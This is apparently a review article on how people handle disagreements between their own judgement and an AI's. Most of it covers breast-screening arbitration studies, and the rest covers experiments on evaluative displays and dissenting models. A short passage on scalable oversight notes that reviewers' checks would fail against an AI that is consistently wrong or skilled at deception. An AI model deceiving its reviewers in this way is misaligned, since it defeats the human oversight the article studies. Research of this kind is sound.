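The weight is positive if the finding is more common when the hypothesis is true, and negative if it is less common. Suppose 40% of basal cell carcinomas bleed, compared with 10% of other lesions. Bleeding then quadruples the odds of basal cell carcinoma. If 20% of these cancers itch, compared with 40% of other lesions, itching halves the odds. If the two findings are independent, together they double the odds.

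But a doctor also needs to know how common the disease is. If one lesion in ten is a basal cell carcinoma, evidence that doubles the odds raises them from 1:9 to 2:9, a probability of only 18%. A display that showed the evidence alone could make this diagnosis look more likely than it is.

In experiments, Le and colleagues found that people who saw evidence for and against each hypothesis made more accurate decisions than those who saw a recommendation or only an explanation. They also relied on the AI less, and underreliance rose slightly. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a later working prototype of this approach, a web application that shows positive and negative evidence for different skin cancer diagnoses.

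Evaluative AI can still mislead a doctor. Highlighting three of seven diseases is a kind of recommendation, and if the right one is among the other four, the doctor may never look at it. In the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, GPT-4's list of five diagnoses may similarly have discouraged radiologists from considering others.

This approach also takes more effort. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) notes that people may prefer a simple recommendation because it is easier. Miller accepts that people who ignore an AI's explanations might ignore its evidence too. He recommends the approach mainly for infrequent decisions with serious consequences, where the person has time to explore. A radiologist with a long list of screening mammograms makes frequent decisions and has little time for each.

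### Arguments for rival answers

Another way to reduce the influence of a single recommendation is to present an argument against it from a different source. Reingold, Shen and Talati (2023), in *Dissenting Explanations*, tried this with a second AI model. They asked 178 people online to judge whether each of 20 hotel reviews was real or fake. One model made a prediction for every review and was wrong on 8 of them.

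Some participants saw this prediction with the words that supported it highlighted. Others also saw another model's opposite prediction, with the words that supported that one highlighted. The second group agreed with the first model's wrong predictions significantly less often, but their overall accuracy was not significantly different. If accuracy was really the same, they must have lost as many correct answers by rejecting correct predictions as they gained by rejecting wrong ones.

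A separate group without AI was right 61% of the time, and no display produced a significantly different result. The second model seems to have mostly cancelled the first model's influence, leaving people to rely on their own judgement.

Another group saw words for and against the prediction, all highlighted by the first model. They followed its wrong predictions more often than people who saw two models disagree. This is a concern for evaluative AI, because evidence on both sides may do little when it comes from one system that also shows its answer. Knowing that another model disagreed may have mattered more than the words that model highlighted.

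A second model also often fails to disagree when the first is wrong. Reingold and colleagues chose all 20 reviews from the 10% on which the two models differed. They tried several ways of training a second model to disagree, but it was right on only 28–40% of the reviews that the first model got wrong. On the rest, both models made the same mistake, so a reviewer would have seen no disagreement. The researchers can also train a model to disagree on any chosen review, but if every prediction came with an objection, the presence of an objection would no longer help people spot errors.

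When people disagree with an AI, they can also discuss the disagreement with it. In *Towards Human-AI Deliberation* (2024), people who did so followed fewer wrong suggestions than those who saw suggestions with explanations. However, the AI was right only half the time, and the paper cautions that the benefit may not carry over to a more accurate AI.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested rival arguments with an AI that was usually right. They study scalable oversight, the search for ways people can check AI systems more capable than themselves. Confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports one's existing beliefs, is a particular risk here because a reviewer who knows the AI is usually right will tend to look for reasons to agree with it.

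In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and the invented language Lojban, and the AI was right on three of the four. Everyone gave an initial answer, talked to the AI and answered again. Before the conversation, half the participants read an AI-written argument for each possible answer.

Those who read the arguments were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for those who did not. This difference was not significant, and the AI alone was right 75% of the time. But the arguments helped on the questions that the AI got wrong. If they made no difference on the other questions, the overall gain of 4 points would imply a gain of about 16 points on the questions the AI got wrong.

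Even so, participants in the two groups combined were right on only 72 of the 192 questions the AI got wrong (38%). In 20 of these 72 cases, the AI did give the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, participants caught it contradicting itself or worked out the answer by questioning it in different ways. Recchia and colleagues point out that these approaches would not work against an AI that was consistently wrong or skilled at deception.

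However, people who read the arguments gave less accurate probabilities for their final answers. A likely reason is that they trusted the AI less, which made them less confident on the three quarters of questions where it was right.

In a second experiment, 106 freelancers had much more time to check the AI's answers. Each answered 48 questions and spent about 20 minutes per question researching online. None of them saw rival arguments, but half received a list of AI-written questions to guide their research, which did not improve their accuracy. After their research, both groups had become more confident in the AI's answers, including the wrong ones. They had all seen the AI's answer before they began, and Recchia and colleagues suspect that each claim they confirmed made them more confident in the AI's conclusion, even when the error was elsewhere.

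## What happens to disagreements in AI-assisted breast screening?

In most of the experiments so far, the person who disagreed with the AI also made the final decision. Breast screening programmes often pass disagreements to other people instead. They developed this procedure for disagreements between two human readers, and researchers have now tested it with an AI in place of one reader or in addition to both.

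### Two readers and a panel

In double reading, two trained readers examine each mammogram, and each decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. The European Commission's breast cancer initiative (ECIBC) estimates that if seven in 1,000 women have breast cancer, double reading finds about six of the cancers and single reading about five. But two readers also raise more false alarms than one, so many programmes leave the final decision to arbitration by another reader or a panel.

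Most screening centres in the UK's National Health Service (NHS) follow one of two rules. Some arbitrate only discordant readings, where one reader wants to recall the woman and the other doesn't. If both want to recall her, she goes straight to further tests. Other centres arbitrate every case in which at least one reader wants a recall. This takes more time, but the arbitrators can stop a false alarm that both readers raised. Hackney, Szczepura and colleagues, in *Review of the Evidence on the Use of Arbitration or Consensus*, found little evidence on how best to resolve discordant readings.

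Human panels dismiss more than half of these disputed cases. AuntMinnie's *Should U.S. radiologists double read mammograms?* describes a study of 187,333 screenings in Dublin between 2010 and 2014. The two readers disagreed in 1.3% of them, and panels of three to five radiologists recalled 40% of those women. These women accounted for 9.4% of all cancers diagnosed. A unit in Northern Ireland had similar results in 2021 and 2022, according to *Meeting Abstracts from the British Society of Breast Radiology annual scientific meeting* (2024). Its panels recalled 312 of 815 women (38%), of whom 40 had cancer.

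Panels also dismiss some women who turn out to have cancer. Radiology Business reports that the Dublin panels missed just eight interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between screenings after a negative result, but the centre's records of such cancers were poor. A Norwegian study of 487,118 women, *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, had better records. Of 911 interval cancers, 117 (12.8%) were in women whom a panel had discussed and dismissed at the previous screening. The odds of an interval cancer were 2.4 times as high for dismissed women as for women whom both readers had cleared. Adding AI to the process therefore can't explain every cancer that arbitrators dismiss.

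### Replacing the second reader

Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, tested what happens at arbitration when an AI replaces the second reader. They started with past mammograms from 50,000 women at two London centres. Google's AI couldn't process 4,354 cases, for example because the woman had breast implants. After a few more exclusions, 45,602 women remained.

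The researchers compared two arrangements for each woman. In the human arm, they used the decisions of the two people who originally read her mammogram. In the AI arm, they kept the first reader's decision and replaced the second reader's with the AI's. Whenever the centre's own rule required arbitration, a new pair of readers decided the case. The pairs came from a pool of 22 accredited readers, only one of whom had used AI before.

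Each pair looked at the current mammogram and any from the previous screening round. They then saw the original readers' opinions or, in the AI arm, the first reader's opinion and the boxes the AI had drawn. The display didn't show how suspicious the AI had rated each box. The pairs arbitrated 8,732 cases in total.

The researchers counted a woman as having cancer if she received a diagnosis within 39 months of the mammogram. By this definition, 723 women had cancer. The original screening had found 352 of these cancers, another 136 were interval cancers, and the next screening round, three years later, found the remaining 235. Overall sensitivity was bound to be low, because the original screening had missed more than half of the cancers. But the long follow-up let the researchers test whether the AI would have led to earlier diagnoses.

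The table shows how many women with cancer were flagged by at least one reader before arbitration, and how many the centre would have recalled after it. The counts are calculated from the published percentages.

| | Human arm, before | Human arm, after | AI arm, before | AI arm, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at the original screening (352) | 352 | 326 | 349 | 325 |
| Interval cancers (136) | 21 | 8 | 44 | 12 |
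| Cancers found at the next round (235) | 30 | 13 | 80 | 19 |
| All cancers (723) | 403 | 347 | 473 | 356 |
| Sensitivity | 55.7% | 48.0% | 65.4% | 49.2% |
| Specificity | 91.3% | 96.5% | 88.2% | 96.8% |

The AI arm had flagged 70 more women with cancer than the human arm before arbitration, but its lead fell to 9 afterward. Arbitration also removed the AI arm's extra false alarms, so its final specificity was slightly higher than the human arm's.

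The final difference in sensitivity was 1.2 percentage points in the AI arm's favour (95% confidence interval −0.7 to 3.2). The researchers had decided in advance that the AI arm would be "noninferior" if it was less than 5 points worse. That margin is generous, especially for specificity, where a 5-point loss would have more than doubled the number of healthy women recalled. But the confidence intervals rule out losses anywhere near that large. On this evidence, the AI could replace the second reader without making screening less accurate, but it would bring very few diagnoses forward.

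The first row of the table slightly favours the human arm. A cancer counts as found at the original screening only if at least one of the two original readers flagged it, so the human arm started with all 352 by definition. The new pairs then dismissed 26 of these women, although the original screening had recalled them. Different arbitrators evidently reach different decisions about the same mammogram, even without AI.

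A companion study shows why including arbitration matters. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested the same AI on mammograms from 115,973 women at five NHS services. The AI was more sensitive than the first human reader (54.1% against 43.7%) and slightly less specific (94.3% against 95.2%). When the researchers simulated replacing the second reader with the AI, the number of cancers flagged before arbitration rose by 17.7%. In the study by Warren and colleagues, the equivalent gain fell from 17% before arbitration to 3% after it.

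Many earlier studies simulated arbitration too. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026), a meta-analysis of 13 studies, found that several had reused the original arbitrator's decision, or the second reader's if there had been no arbitration. Those readers had never seen the AI's marks, so the simulations can't show how people respond when an AI disagrees with a colleague.

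### Fewer readings but more arbitration

Replacing the second reader with AI halved the number of human screening readings, from 91,204 to 45,602. The reduction was 46% after allowing for the women whose images the AI couldn't process, who would still need two human readers. The number of arbitrations rose by 53%, from 3,449 to 5,283.

The increase in arbitrations depended heavily on each centre's rule for which cases to arbitrate. The first centre arbitrated only cases on which the two readers disagreed, and its arbitrations rose from 891 to 2,158 (142%). The second centre arbitrated every recall, and its arbitrations rose from 2,558 to 3,125 (22%). There, every woman flagged by the first reader already went to arbitration, so changing the second reader affected arbitration only for women the first reader had cleared.

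The first centre's original number may also have been low because second readers were influenced by the first reader's decision, which Kelly and colleagues report they could see at both centres. If seeing it made them more likely to agree, some of the agreement between humans was anchoring. The AI judged each mammogram without knowing the first reader's decision, so in that case it would have disagreed more often than a human second reader even if it was just as good.

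Warren and colleagues assume that an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading, and estimate that the AI would save 36% of reading time at the first centre and 44% at the second. On the same assumption, their published counts give savings of only about 33% and 34%, close to the 32% that Kelly and colleagues calculated for five services. At the first centre, an arbitration would still have to take as long as 18 readings to cancel out the saving.

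However, an hour of arbitration can be harder to staff than an hour of reading. Some services employ radiographers to read mammograms but not to arbitrate. Replacing a radiographer's readings with an AI's would then create more work for radiologists, and the NHS already has 30% fewer radiologists than it needs.

The amount of arbitration also depends on the AI's threshold for flagging a mammogram. Kelly and colleagues ran the AI in the background at 12 screening sites in 2023, with a threshold based on mammograms from 2016. It flagged 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. The researchers raised the threshold after about two weeks, and the AI's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. If the AI had been the second reader, the arbitrators would have had many extra cases to review in those first weeks. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence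 in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 review, concludes that whether AI increases recalls seems to depend on the threshold and the arbitration process rather than the algorithm.

### The 93 cancers that arbitrators dismissed

In the AI arm, arbitrators decided not to recall 117 women with cancer, 93 of whom the AI had flagged. Of these 93 cancers, the original screening had found 13, the next screening round found 52, and 28 were interval cancers. Google's own account of the research, *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* (Xi and Golden, 2026), says that the arbitrators "mistakenly overruled" the AI in all 93 cases.

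It is fair to say the arbitrators made a mistake on the 13 cancers found at the original screening, since the original readers saw enough on the same images to recall these women. It is less clear that the arbitrators made a mistake on the other 80, given the evidence they had.

One reason is that the AI often correctly flagged a woman for cancer but marked the wrong location. Experts who took no part in the arbitration had marked where the cancer was, or where it later appeared, for 84 of the 93 women.

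| What the AI had marked | Women |
|---|---|
| The cancer and nothing else | 24 |
| The cancer and at least one other place | 20 |
| One of the woman's cancers but not another | 4 |
| Only the wrong place | 36 |

In the last group, an arbitrator who examined the AI's box and saw no cancer there was correct. Recalling these women might still have led to earlier diagnoses, but only if the follow-up tests had happened to cover the right part of the breast. Kelly and colleagues found the same problem in their larger sample. The AI flagged 25% of the women who later had interval cancers, but it marked the precise spot in only 58% of those it flagged, or about one in seven of all the women with interval cancers.

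The false boxes may also have made the correct ones less convincing. The 93 cases had an average of 1.27 false boxes each, compared with 0.52 for all women with cancer. An arbitrator who has just rejected two boxes on a mammogram may be less likely to trust the third.

Earlier mammograms were another reason to dismiss the AI's findings. Arbitrators compare the current image with the previous one because a growing or new spot is more suspicious than one that has looked the same for three years. Google's AI doesn't analyse earlier images. Of the 93 women, 75.3% had an earlier mammogram, compared with about half of all the women who went to arbitration in the AI arm. The arbitrators reported that the earlier image had changed their decision in about two thirds of the 93 cases that had one. (The paper gives this figure as 65.7% in one place and 71% in another.)

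The difference could easily be chance, since the smaller group had only about 70 women. The arbitrators also reported that earlier images changed their decision in 60% of all the AI-arm cases that had them, so the difference doesn't establish that the images misled them. A stable appearance is evidence against cancer, though some cancers grow slowly enough to look unchanged. To show whether comparing images helped overall, the researchers would need to report how many false alarms the arbitrators dismissed because of a stable appearance.

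Recalling a woman also doesn't guarantee that doctors will find her cancer. In a Swiss study, *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, panels had discussed the previous screening mammograms of 26.1% of the women with interval cancers. About half of these women, 13.5% of the total, had further tests that found no cancer. When radiologists reviewed the old mammograms, they judged that screening had potentially missed 31.1% of the interval cancers and saw nothing abnormal in the rest. Warren and colleagues count every recalled woman with cancer as a success, so both arms of their study probably look better than they would in practice.

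The arbitrators also dismissed the AI's flags for 2,307 healthy women. If they had recalled everyone the AI flagged, they would have caught the 93 cancers, with about 25 false alarms for each. Among the women they did recall in the AI arm, there were about four false alarms per cancer. Whether 25 is too many depends on how much earlier diagnosis would have helped the 93 women, which the study did not measure.

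Still, for cancers that the original screening had missed, arbitration in either arm worked no better than recalling the same share of flagged women at random. In the AI arm, the arbitrators recalled 25% of the flagged interval and next-round cancers and about 27% of the false alarms. In the human arm, they recalled 41% and 40%. The arbitrators seem to have applied a stricter threshold in the AI arm but were no better at telling these cancers from harmless findings.

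A stricter threshold could reflect distrust. In a survey after the study, 15 of 21 arbitrators said they "somewhat trusted" the AI, the second-lowest of five options. Twelve said it was unreliable when there were earlier images, and twelve said it flagged too many calcium deposits. The images may also have supported the AI's flags less convincingly. Researchers could separate the two explanations by showing arbitrators the same boxes and varying only whether they came from an AI or a colleague, as in the smaller double-reading experiment that concealed the first reader's identity.

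### Adding the AI as an extra reader

An AI that replaces one of the two human readers can miss cancers that this reader would have caught. Programmes can avoid this by keeping both readers and using the AI only to prompt them to re-examine cases they have cleared.

de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, tried this with 10,889 women in Aberdeen, in a study called GEMINI. Two people read each mammogram, with arbitration if needed, and none of them saw the AI's opinion. If they decided not to recall a woman whom the AI had flagged, two or three arbitrators looked again with the AI's marks in view.

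This happened in 1,345 cases. The arbitrators recalled 55 of the women (4.1%), 11 of whom had cancer. Routine screening had found 106 cancers, so the extra reviews increased detection by 10.4%. Seven of the 11 cancers were invasive, and three of the other four were high-grade.

Arbitrators had already dismissed four of the 11 women's cases before the AI's flag prompted another look. People on these panels can therefore change their minds in response to an AI, although the cancers dismissed in the London study might suggest otherwise.

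The arbitrators settled 63% of the extra reviews within 30 seconds and recalled 0.8% of those women, compared with 31% in the few reviews that took more than two minutes. Harder cases presumably take longer, so the higher recall rate doesn't mean that longer reviews would have found more cancers. Even if every review had taken the maximum for its time band, the total would have been about 18 hours of panel time, or less than two hours for each additional cancer found.

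The arbitrators' most common reason for deciding against recall (53.6%) was that nothing had changed notably since the previous mammogram. Another 30.2% of the dismissed cases had a mark on something that looked benign. Nobody knows yet how many of these 1,290 women had a cancer that the panel missed, because the three-year follow-up is not complete.

The extra reviews alone increased the workload by 6%. De Vries and colleagues calculate that a programme could cut the workload by up to 31% overall if the AI also replaced the second reader whenever it agreed with the first that a woman didn't need recalling. This part was a simulation, so the first readers did not know that theirs might be the only human decision.

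In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026) added a different AI to double reading for 15,356 women in Germany. The AI sent another 861 cases to the panel, raising its workload by 61%. The panel recalled 149 more women and found 10 more cancers. Detection rose by about 10% in both studies, but the German panel recalled nearly three times as many women to achieve this.

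The extra cancers in Germany may also have been less urgent than average. All nine invasive cancers found only by the AI were of a comparatively slow-growing type. Finding such a cancer early can spare a woman harsher treatment later, but some would never have caused harm. The AI missed 13 cancers that the human readers found, including four of an aggressive type called triple-negative.

### Whose flag do panels believe?

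Panels might treat an AI's flag differently from a colleague's. The best evidence comes from ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial in which two radiologists and an AI each read the mammograms of 54,991 women independently. If any of the three flagged a mammogram, a panel discussed whether to recall the woman. In *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues sorted the panel's decisions by who had flagged the mammogram.

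| Who flagged the mammogram | Cases | Recalled | Cancers found | Cancers per 100 recalls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 | 3.4 |
| AI alone | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 | 22 |
| Two radiologists | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 | 2.5 |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 | 25 |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 | 34 |

The panels recalled women flagged by a single radiologist three times as often as women flagged by the AI, but among the women recalled, those flagged by the AI were more than six times as likely to have cancer. Dembrower and colleagues suspect that radiologists rely less on an AI than on each other. If so, the trial underestimates how many cancers the AI could help to find.

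These figures don't prove that the panels held the AI to a stricter standard. Suppose a panel recalls any woman whose chance of cancer seems above 2%. If most of the AI's flags are obviously harmless and a few are obviously cancer, the panel will recall few of those women and find cancer in many of the women it recalls. If most of a radiologist's flags are borderline, the same panel will recall more of the women but find cancer in a smaller share of those recalled. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* quotes the researchers' alternative explanation, that the AI may respond to signs that are less obvious to a radiologist.

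The comparison between pairs of readers is harder to explain away. When the AI and one radiologist flagged the same women, at least 9.7% of them had cancer. When two radiologists flagged women and the AI didn't, the panel found cancer in 1.4%, even though it recalled a larger share of them. A panel that knew these rates would have had good reason to take the first group more seriously. The lack of an AI flag was informative too, since only nine of the 360 women who had further tests after two radiologists, but not the AI, flagged them had cancer.

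To find out how many cancers the panels wrongly dismissed, the researchers need to follow the women who weren't recalled. They planned to count interval cancers once enough time had passed. If these are much more common among women flagged only by the AI than among those flagged only by a radiologist, that would strengthen the case that the panels underrated the AI.

Panels are more receptive when the AI flags fewer women. In the German programme where radiologists could choose to use an AI, the "safety net" alert appeared in 0.9% of examinations in the AI group. Eisemann and colleagues report that radiologists accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 alerts. Panels then recalled 541 of these women, and 204 had cancer. The safety net found one cancer for every 11 alerts, compared with one for every 122 extra reviews in Aberdeen. This comparison somewhat overstates the safety net's advantage, because the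 alerts went to individual radiologists, and the other reader might have caught some of these cancers anyway.

### Letting the AI decide how many people look

The strongest evidence that AI can improve screening comes from the Swedish MASAI trial, in which the AI had no separate vote. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or AI-supported screening. In the AI-supported group, the AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the AI's marks on mammograms that scored 8 or more.

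MASAI also had radiologists recall women in the top 1% of AI risk unless they saw an obvious false positive, according to the meta-analysis by Sossavi and colleagues. Under this rule, a radiologist needs a reason to dismiss the AI's finding, when usually they would need a reason to accept it.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without it (p = 0.031), and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. These sensitivities are much higher than those in the London study, mainly because they exclude cancers found at the next screening round.

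There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it. The ratio of these rates is 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the trial shows that AI support did not increase interval cancers by more than about a fifth, but it does not show that AI support reduced them. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports a 44% reduction in screen-reading workload.

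MASAI used a different AI, a shorter follow-up and Swedish radiologists, so its better results don't show that its way of handling disagreements is better than arbitration. The trial also changed several things at once, so the gain could have come from the marks, the second reading of high-risk mammograms, or the rule for the top 1%.

The NHS is now testing a similar approach. NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial* announces that recruitment has begun for a trial of nearly 700,000 women at 30 sites. dpa-AFX's *NHS Launches Major Trial To Find If AI Can Diagnose Breast Cancer* reports that one group will have standard double reading and two groups will have AI-assisted screening. In the AI-assisted groups, one expert will check the mammograms with a low likelihood of cancer, and two experts will check the rest.

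## How should a review of disagreements be organised?

A structured disagreement review is a set procedure that specifies which cases someone will look at again, who will look, whether they will know which answer came from the AI, what evidence they will see, and which answer stands if they remain unsure. It also specifies how reviewers record their reasons and how they learn whether they were right. An organisation without rules like those of breast screening has to decide these points itself. Researchers have tested only some of the choices, and the rest have to be decided by argument.

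### How much a second look can achieve

Take cases with two possible answers. Let *h* be the human's error rate, *a* the AI's error rate, and *c* the share of all cases in which both are wrong. Only the human is wrong in *h* − *c* of cases, and only the AI is wrong in *a* − *c*. They disagree in exactly these cases, so the share of disagreements is

*h* + *a* − 2*c*.

Reviewing only the disagreements can raise accuracy to at most 1 − *c*, because the shared errors remain even if reviewers settle every disagreement correctly.

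Now suppose reviewers are right in a share *r* of the disagreements. The errors that remain are the shared ones plus the disagreements they get wrong, or *c* + (1 − *r*)(*h* + *a* − 2*c*). The AI alone makes *a* errors, so review improves on it only if

*r* > (*h* − *c*) / (*h* + *a* − 2*c*).

The right-hand side is the share of disagreements in which the AI is right. A reviewer who always sides with the AI will be right in that same share, so reviewers add something only if they are right more often than that.

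In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, the human was wrong in 20% and the AI in 10%. Their errors were independent, so *c* is 2%. The table shows what changes if the errors overlap more.

| | *c* = 2% | *c* = 6% |
|---|---|---|
| Cases where human and AI agree | 74% | 82% |
| Agreed answers that are wrong | 2.7% | 7.3% |
| Cases to review | 26% | 18% |
| Best attainable accuracy | 98% | 94% |
| Disagreements reviewers must get right to beat the AI | more than 69% | more than 78% |

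The human and the AI are each as accurate as before, but they agree more often. This looks reassuring and leaves fewer cases to review, even though the best possible result is worse. In the extreme case, the human makes every error the AI makes (*c* = 10%). They then agree 90% of the time, and the AI is right in every disagreement, so review can only do harm.

When there are more than two possible answers, the human and the AI can disagree and both be wrong, so reviewers would see some of the cases where both are wrong.

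### Checking cases where human and AI agree

Human and AI errors overlap in breast screening. Frazer, Peña-Solorzano and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of AI-integrated pathways with human-AI interaction in population mammographic screening*, ran an AI on 149,105 past examinations from the Australian state of Victoria. If the AI had flagged the tenth of examinations it rated most suspicious, it would have caught 92.7% of the cancers that screening had found, but only 42.2% of the interval cancers, which screening had missed. If human and AI errors were independent, both figures would be near 82%. Some interval cancers are invisible on the earlier mammogram, so reviewing the same image again would not reveal them.

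Agreement can also be high because the human follows the AI. *Human-in-the-Loop AI-Assisted Full Text Review for Safety Evidence Identification* (Nowak, Borowiack and colleagues, 2026) reports an accuracy of about 98% for an AI that selects medical papers for drug safety reviews. An experienced reviewer saw each suggestion with the AI's reasoning and accepted or rejected it, and the reviewer's decision counted as the correct answer. Any AI error the reviewer overlooked would therefore have raised the measured accuracy.

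To find shared errors before they cause harm, an organisation has to check some of the cases where the human and the AI agree. In the example, a random sample of 200 such cases would contain about 5 errors if *c* is 2% and about 15 if it is 6%. That difference is usually enough to tell the two values apart, provided the person checking doesn't make the same errors.

*A retrospective audit of an artificial intelligence software* (Pettet, West and colleagues, 2024) describes an audit at a British company that reads scans remotely for hospitals and uses an AI to flag bleeding in the brain. Thirty radiologists checked 1,315 head scans, chosen at random whether or not anyone had disagreed about them. They found bleeding in 112 scans. The AI had missed 16 of these and raised 69 false alarms. An audit of the AI's alarms alone would have missed all 16, although the radiologists considered none of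 these misses significant.

The auditors also had the radiologists' original reports, so the company could have counted how many of the 16 bleeds the radiologists had missed too. That count would have been a direct estimate of shared errors, but Pettet and colleagues left errors in the original reports out of their analysis.

Sampling matters even more when no human reads the case, because there is no human report to compare with the AI's answer. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (2026) suggests that radiologists should report a random selection of the X-rays that an AI has classified as normal.

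### Which disagreements to review

Chow, Lee and Wu (2025) interviewed 16 radiologists in Europe and the United States for *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*. The radiologists' most common way of monitoring an AI was to compare its results with radiology reports afterwards. This comparison can also reveal the radiologists' own mistakes.

In *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, Topff, Steltenpool and colleagues (2024) tried this on 25,104 X-rays from two Dutch hospitals. One program analysed the images and another extracted the findings from the signed reports. In 5,289 cases (21.1%), the first program detected a potentially important finding that did not seem to be in the report. A radiologist employed by the manufacturer reviewed all of these in under five hours, at about three seconds each, and passed 47 to the hospitals. The hospitals'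 radiologists confirmed 35 as important missed findings, including 25 lung nodules and 6 collapsed lungs.

The review confirmed only one finding for every 151 disagreements, but each confirmed finding took less than nine minutes of the first radiologist's time. It took so little time because the radiologist dismissed nearly every disagreement at a glance. Nobody rechecked the 5,242 dismissed cases, so the number of important findings among them is unknown.

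If every difference counts as a disagreement, there may be too many disagreements to review. *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* (Sodhi-Kalra, Jha and Digumarthy, 2026) compared an AI's output with the signed reports for 650 scans at Massachusetts General Hospital. The two differed on the number, size, location or type of nodules in 84% of scans. A senior radiologist who reviewed the differences agreed with the original report in all but two scans.

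Sorting the disagreements by cause makes such a result more useful. The researchers judged that disagreements on 340 scans could affect a patient's care. The disagreement was about whether a nodule was present in 180 of these scans, its size in 70, its location in 50 and its type in 40. A hospital could review the first group and ignore small differences in size. However, the categories have to be applied consistently. The paper generally uses 6 mm as the threshold for a nodule that matters, but its examples of serious disagreements include nodules of 2 mm and 4 mm.

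For measurements, a difference larger than a set tolerance can trigger a review. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (2026), a set of guidelines for ultrasound, advises repeating a measurement by hand if the automated and manual values differ by more than a locally agreed amount. The guidelines present this as their authors' own recommendation, not as a test result.

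Reviewers can also step in before the AI has finished. In *Where Must the Human Remain in the Loop?*, Dhaundiyal, Prasad and colleagues (2026) examined 100 intermediate outputs of an AI that prepares evidence for health technology assessment, which evaluates whether treatments are worth paying for. Experts found errors in 40 of them, including 14 serious enough to count as "material". The researchers then compared possible points for a human check.

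| When an expert checks | Errors left | Material errors left |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 40 | 14 |
| Only at the end | 24 | 1 |
| Midway, after the evidence has been extracted and compared | 14 | 0 |
| At every critical step | 0 | 0 |

The researchers decided in advance which kinds of error each checkpoint could catch and assumed that it would catch them. No expert caught these errors at the checkpoints. If each of those catches succeeded only 70% of the time, about 29 errors would remain after a final check, 22 after a midway check and 12 after checks at every step. Early checks would still leave fewer errors, but that ranking also follows from the assumptions. The argument for early checks is sensible, since a mistake is easier to see before later work hides it, but this study doesn't test it.

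### Who should look again

Disputed cases are often hard, so they need the best available reviewers. In the Australian data, the AI was more accurate than the average first or second reader but less accurate than the average third reader on the cases that third readers settled. Frazer and colleagues, who simulated several arrangements, therefore suggest giving the AI a junior role and leaving arbitration to a person.

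| Arrangement | Sensitivity | Specificity | Change in human readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people, with a third for disagreements | 79.8% | 96.0% | – |
| AI replaces the second reader | 82.3% | 96.3% | −48% |
| AI settles clear cases, people read the rest | 81.7% | 96.6% | −81% |
| AI chooses between one reader and the full procedure | 77.2% | 95.7% | −46% |
| AI alone | 75.0% | 96.0% | −100% |

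In a simulation, replacing the second reader with AI found 33 more cancers and produced 354 fewer false alarms than the existing procedure, but required 11.6% more third readings. The simulation assumed that the AI's answer did not influence anyone.

The researchers then added automation bias by making the third reader switch to the AI's answer in a certain share of the cases where the two disagreed, whether or not the AI was right. If the third reader always switches, the AI decides every case, even though two people still examine mammograms. When the first reader and the AI agree, their shared answer stands, and when they disagree, the third reader chooses the AI's answer. Sensitivity then falls to 75.0%, the same as the AI achieves alone.

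The arrangement can tolerate some bias, since sensitivity dropped below that of the existing procedure only when the third reader switched in roughly 30% or more of these disagreements. A programme with just one reader would even benefit if that reader deferred to the AI, because the AI was more sensitive than the average radiologist. Automation bias is most harmful where several people would otherwise correct each other and the AI.

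But the simulation may be too optimistic about the third readers. Frazer and colleagues modelled these readers on past cases, in which no AI was involved and third readers appeared to recognise 97.5% of cancers. That figure is inflated because a cancer that a third reader dismissed counted as a miss only if it was found before the next screening. In the London study, real arbitrators dismissed most of the interval and next-round cancers that the AI or the first reader had flagged.

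Reviewers should also be independent of the work they judge. In the head-scan audit, no auditor checked their own reports. This precaution is easy to justify, but the audit did not measure its effect.

### What reviewers should know and see

If the review hides which answer came from the AI, reviewers can't trust or dismiss it on reputation, but disclosing the source lets them take the AI's characteristic errors into account. In the head-scan audit, for example, 21 of the 69 false alarms came from scans in which the patient had moved, and the manufacturer already warned users about such scans.

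The mammogram study with four second readers is the main experimental evidence on whether a reviewer choosing between two conflicting answers should know which one is the AI's. It doesn't settle the question because its comparison mixed AI and human first readers.

A reviewer could examine the case first, then see both answers without labels, and learn which source gave each answer only after choosing between them. The auditors of the head scans did look at each scan before the report and the AI's output, but they knew which was which, and Pettet and colleagues acknowledge that this could have biased them. The rationale for the full sequence is plausible, but these studies did not try it.

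Reviewers also need evidence that can settle the disagreement. The manufacturer's radiologist in the Dutch study had no access to earlier X-rays. Of the 12 findings that the hospitals rejected, 3 were already known and had not changed since an earlier image. Three unnecessary referrals are acceptable for such a quick first check, but whoever makes the final decision should have the patient's history.

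### If doubt remains

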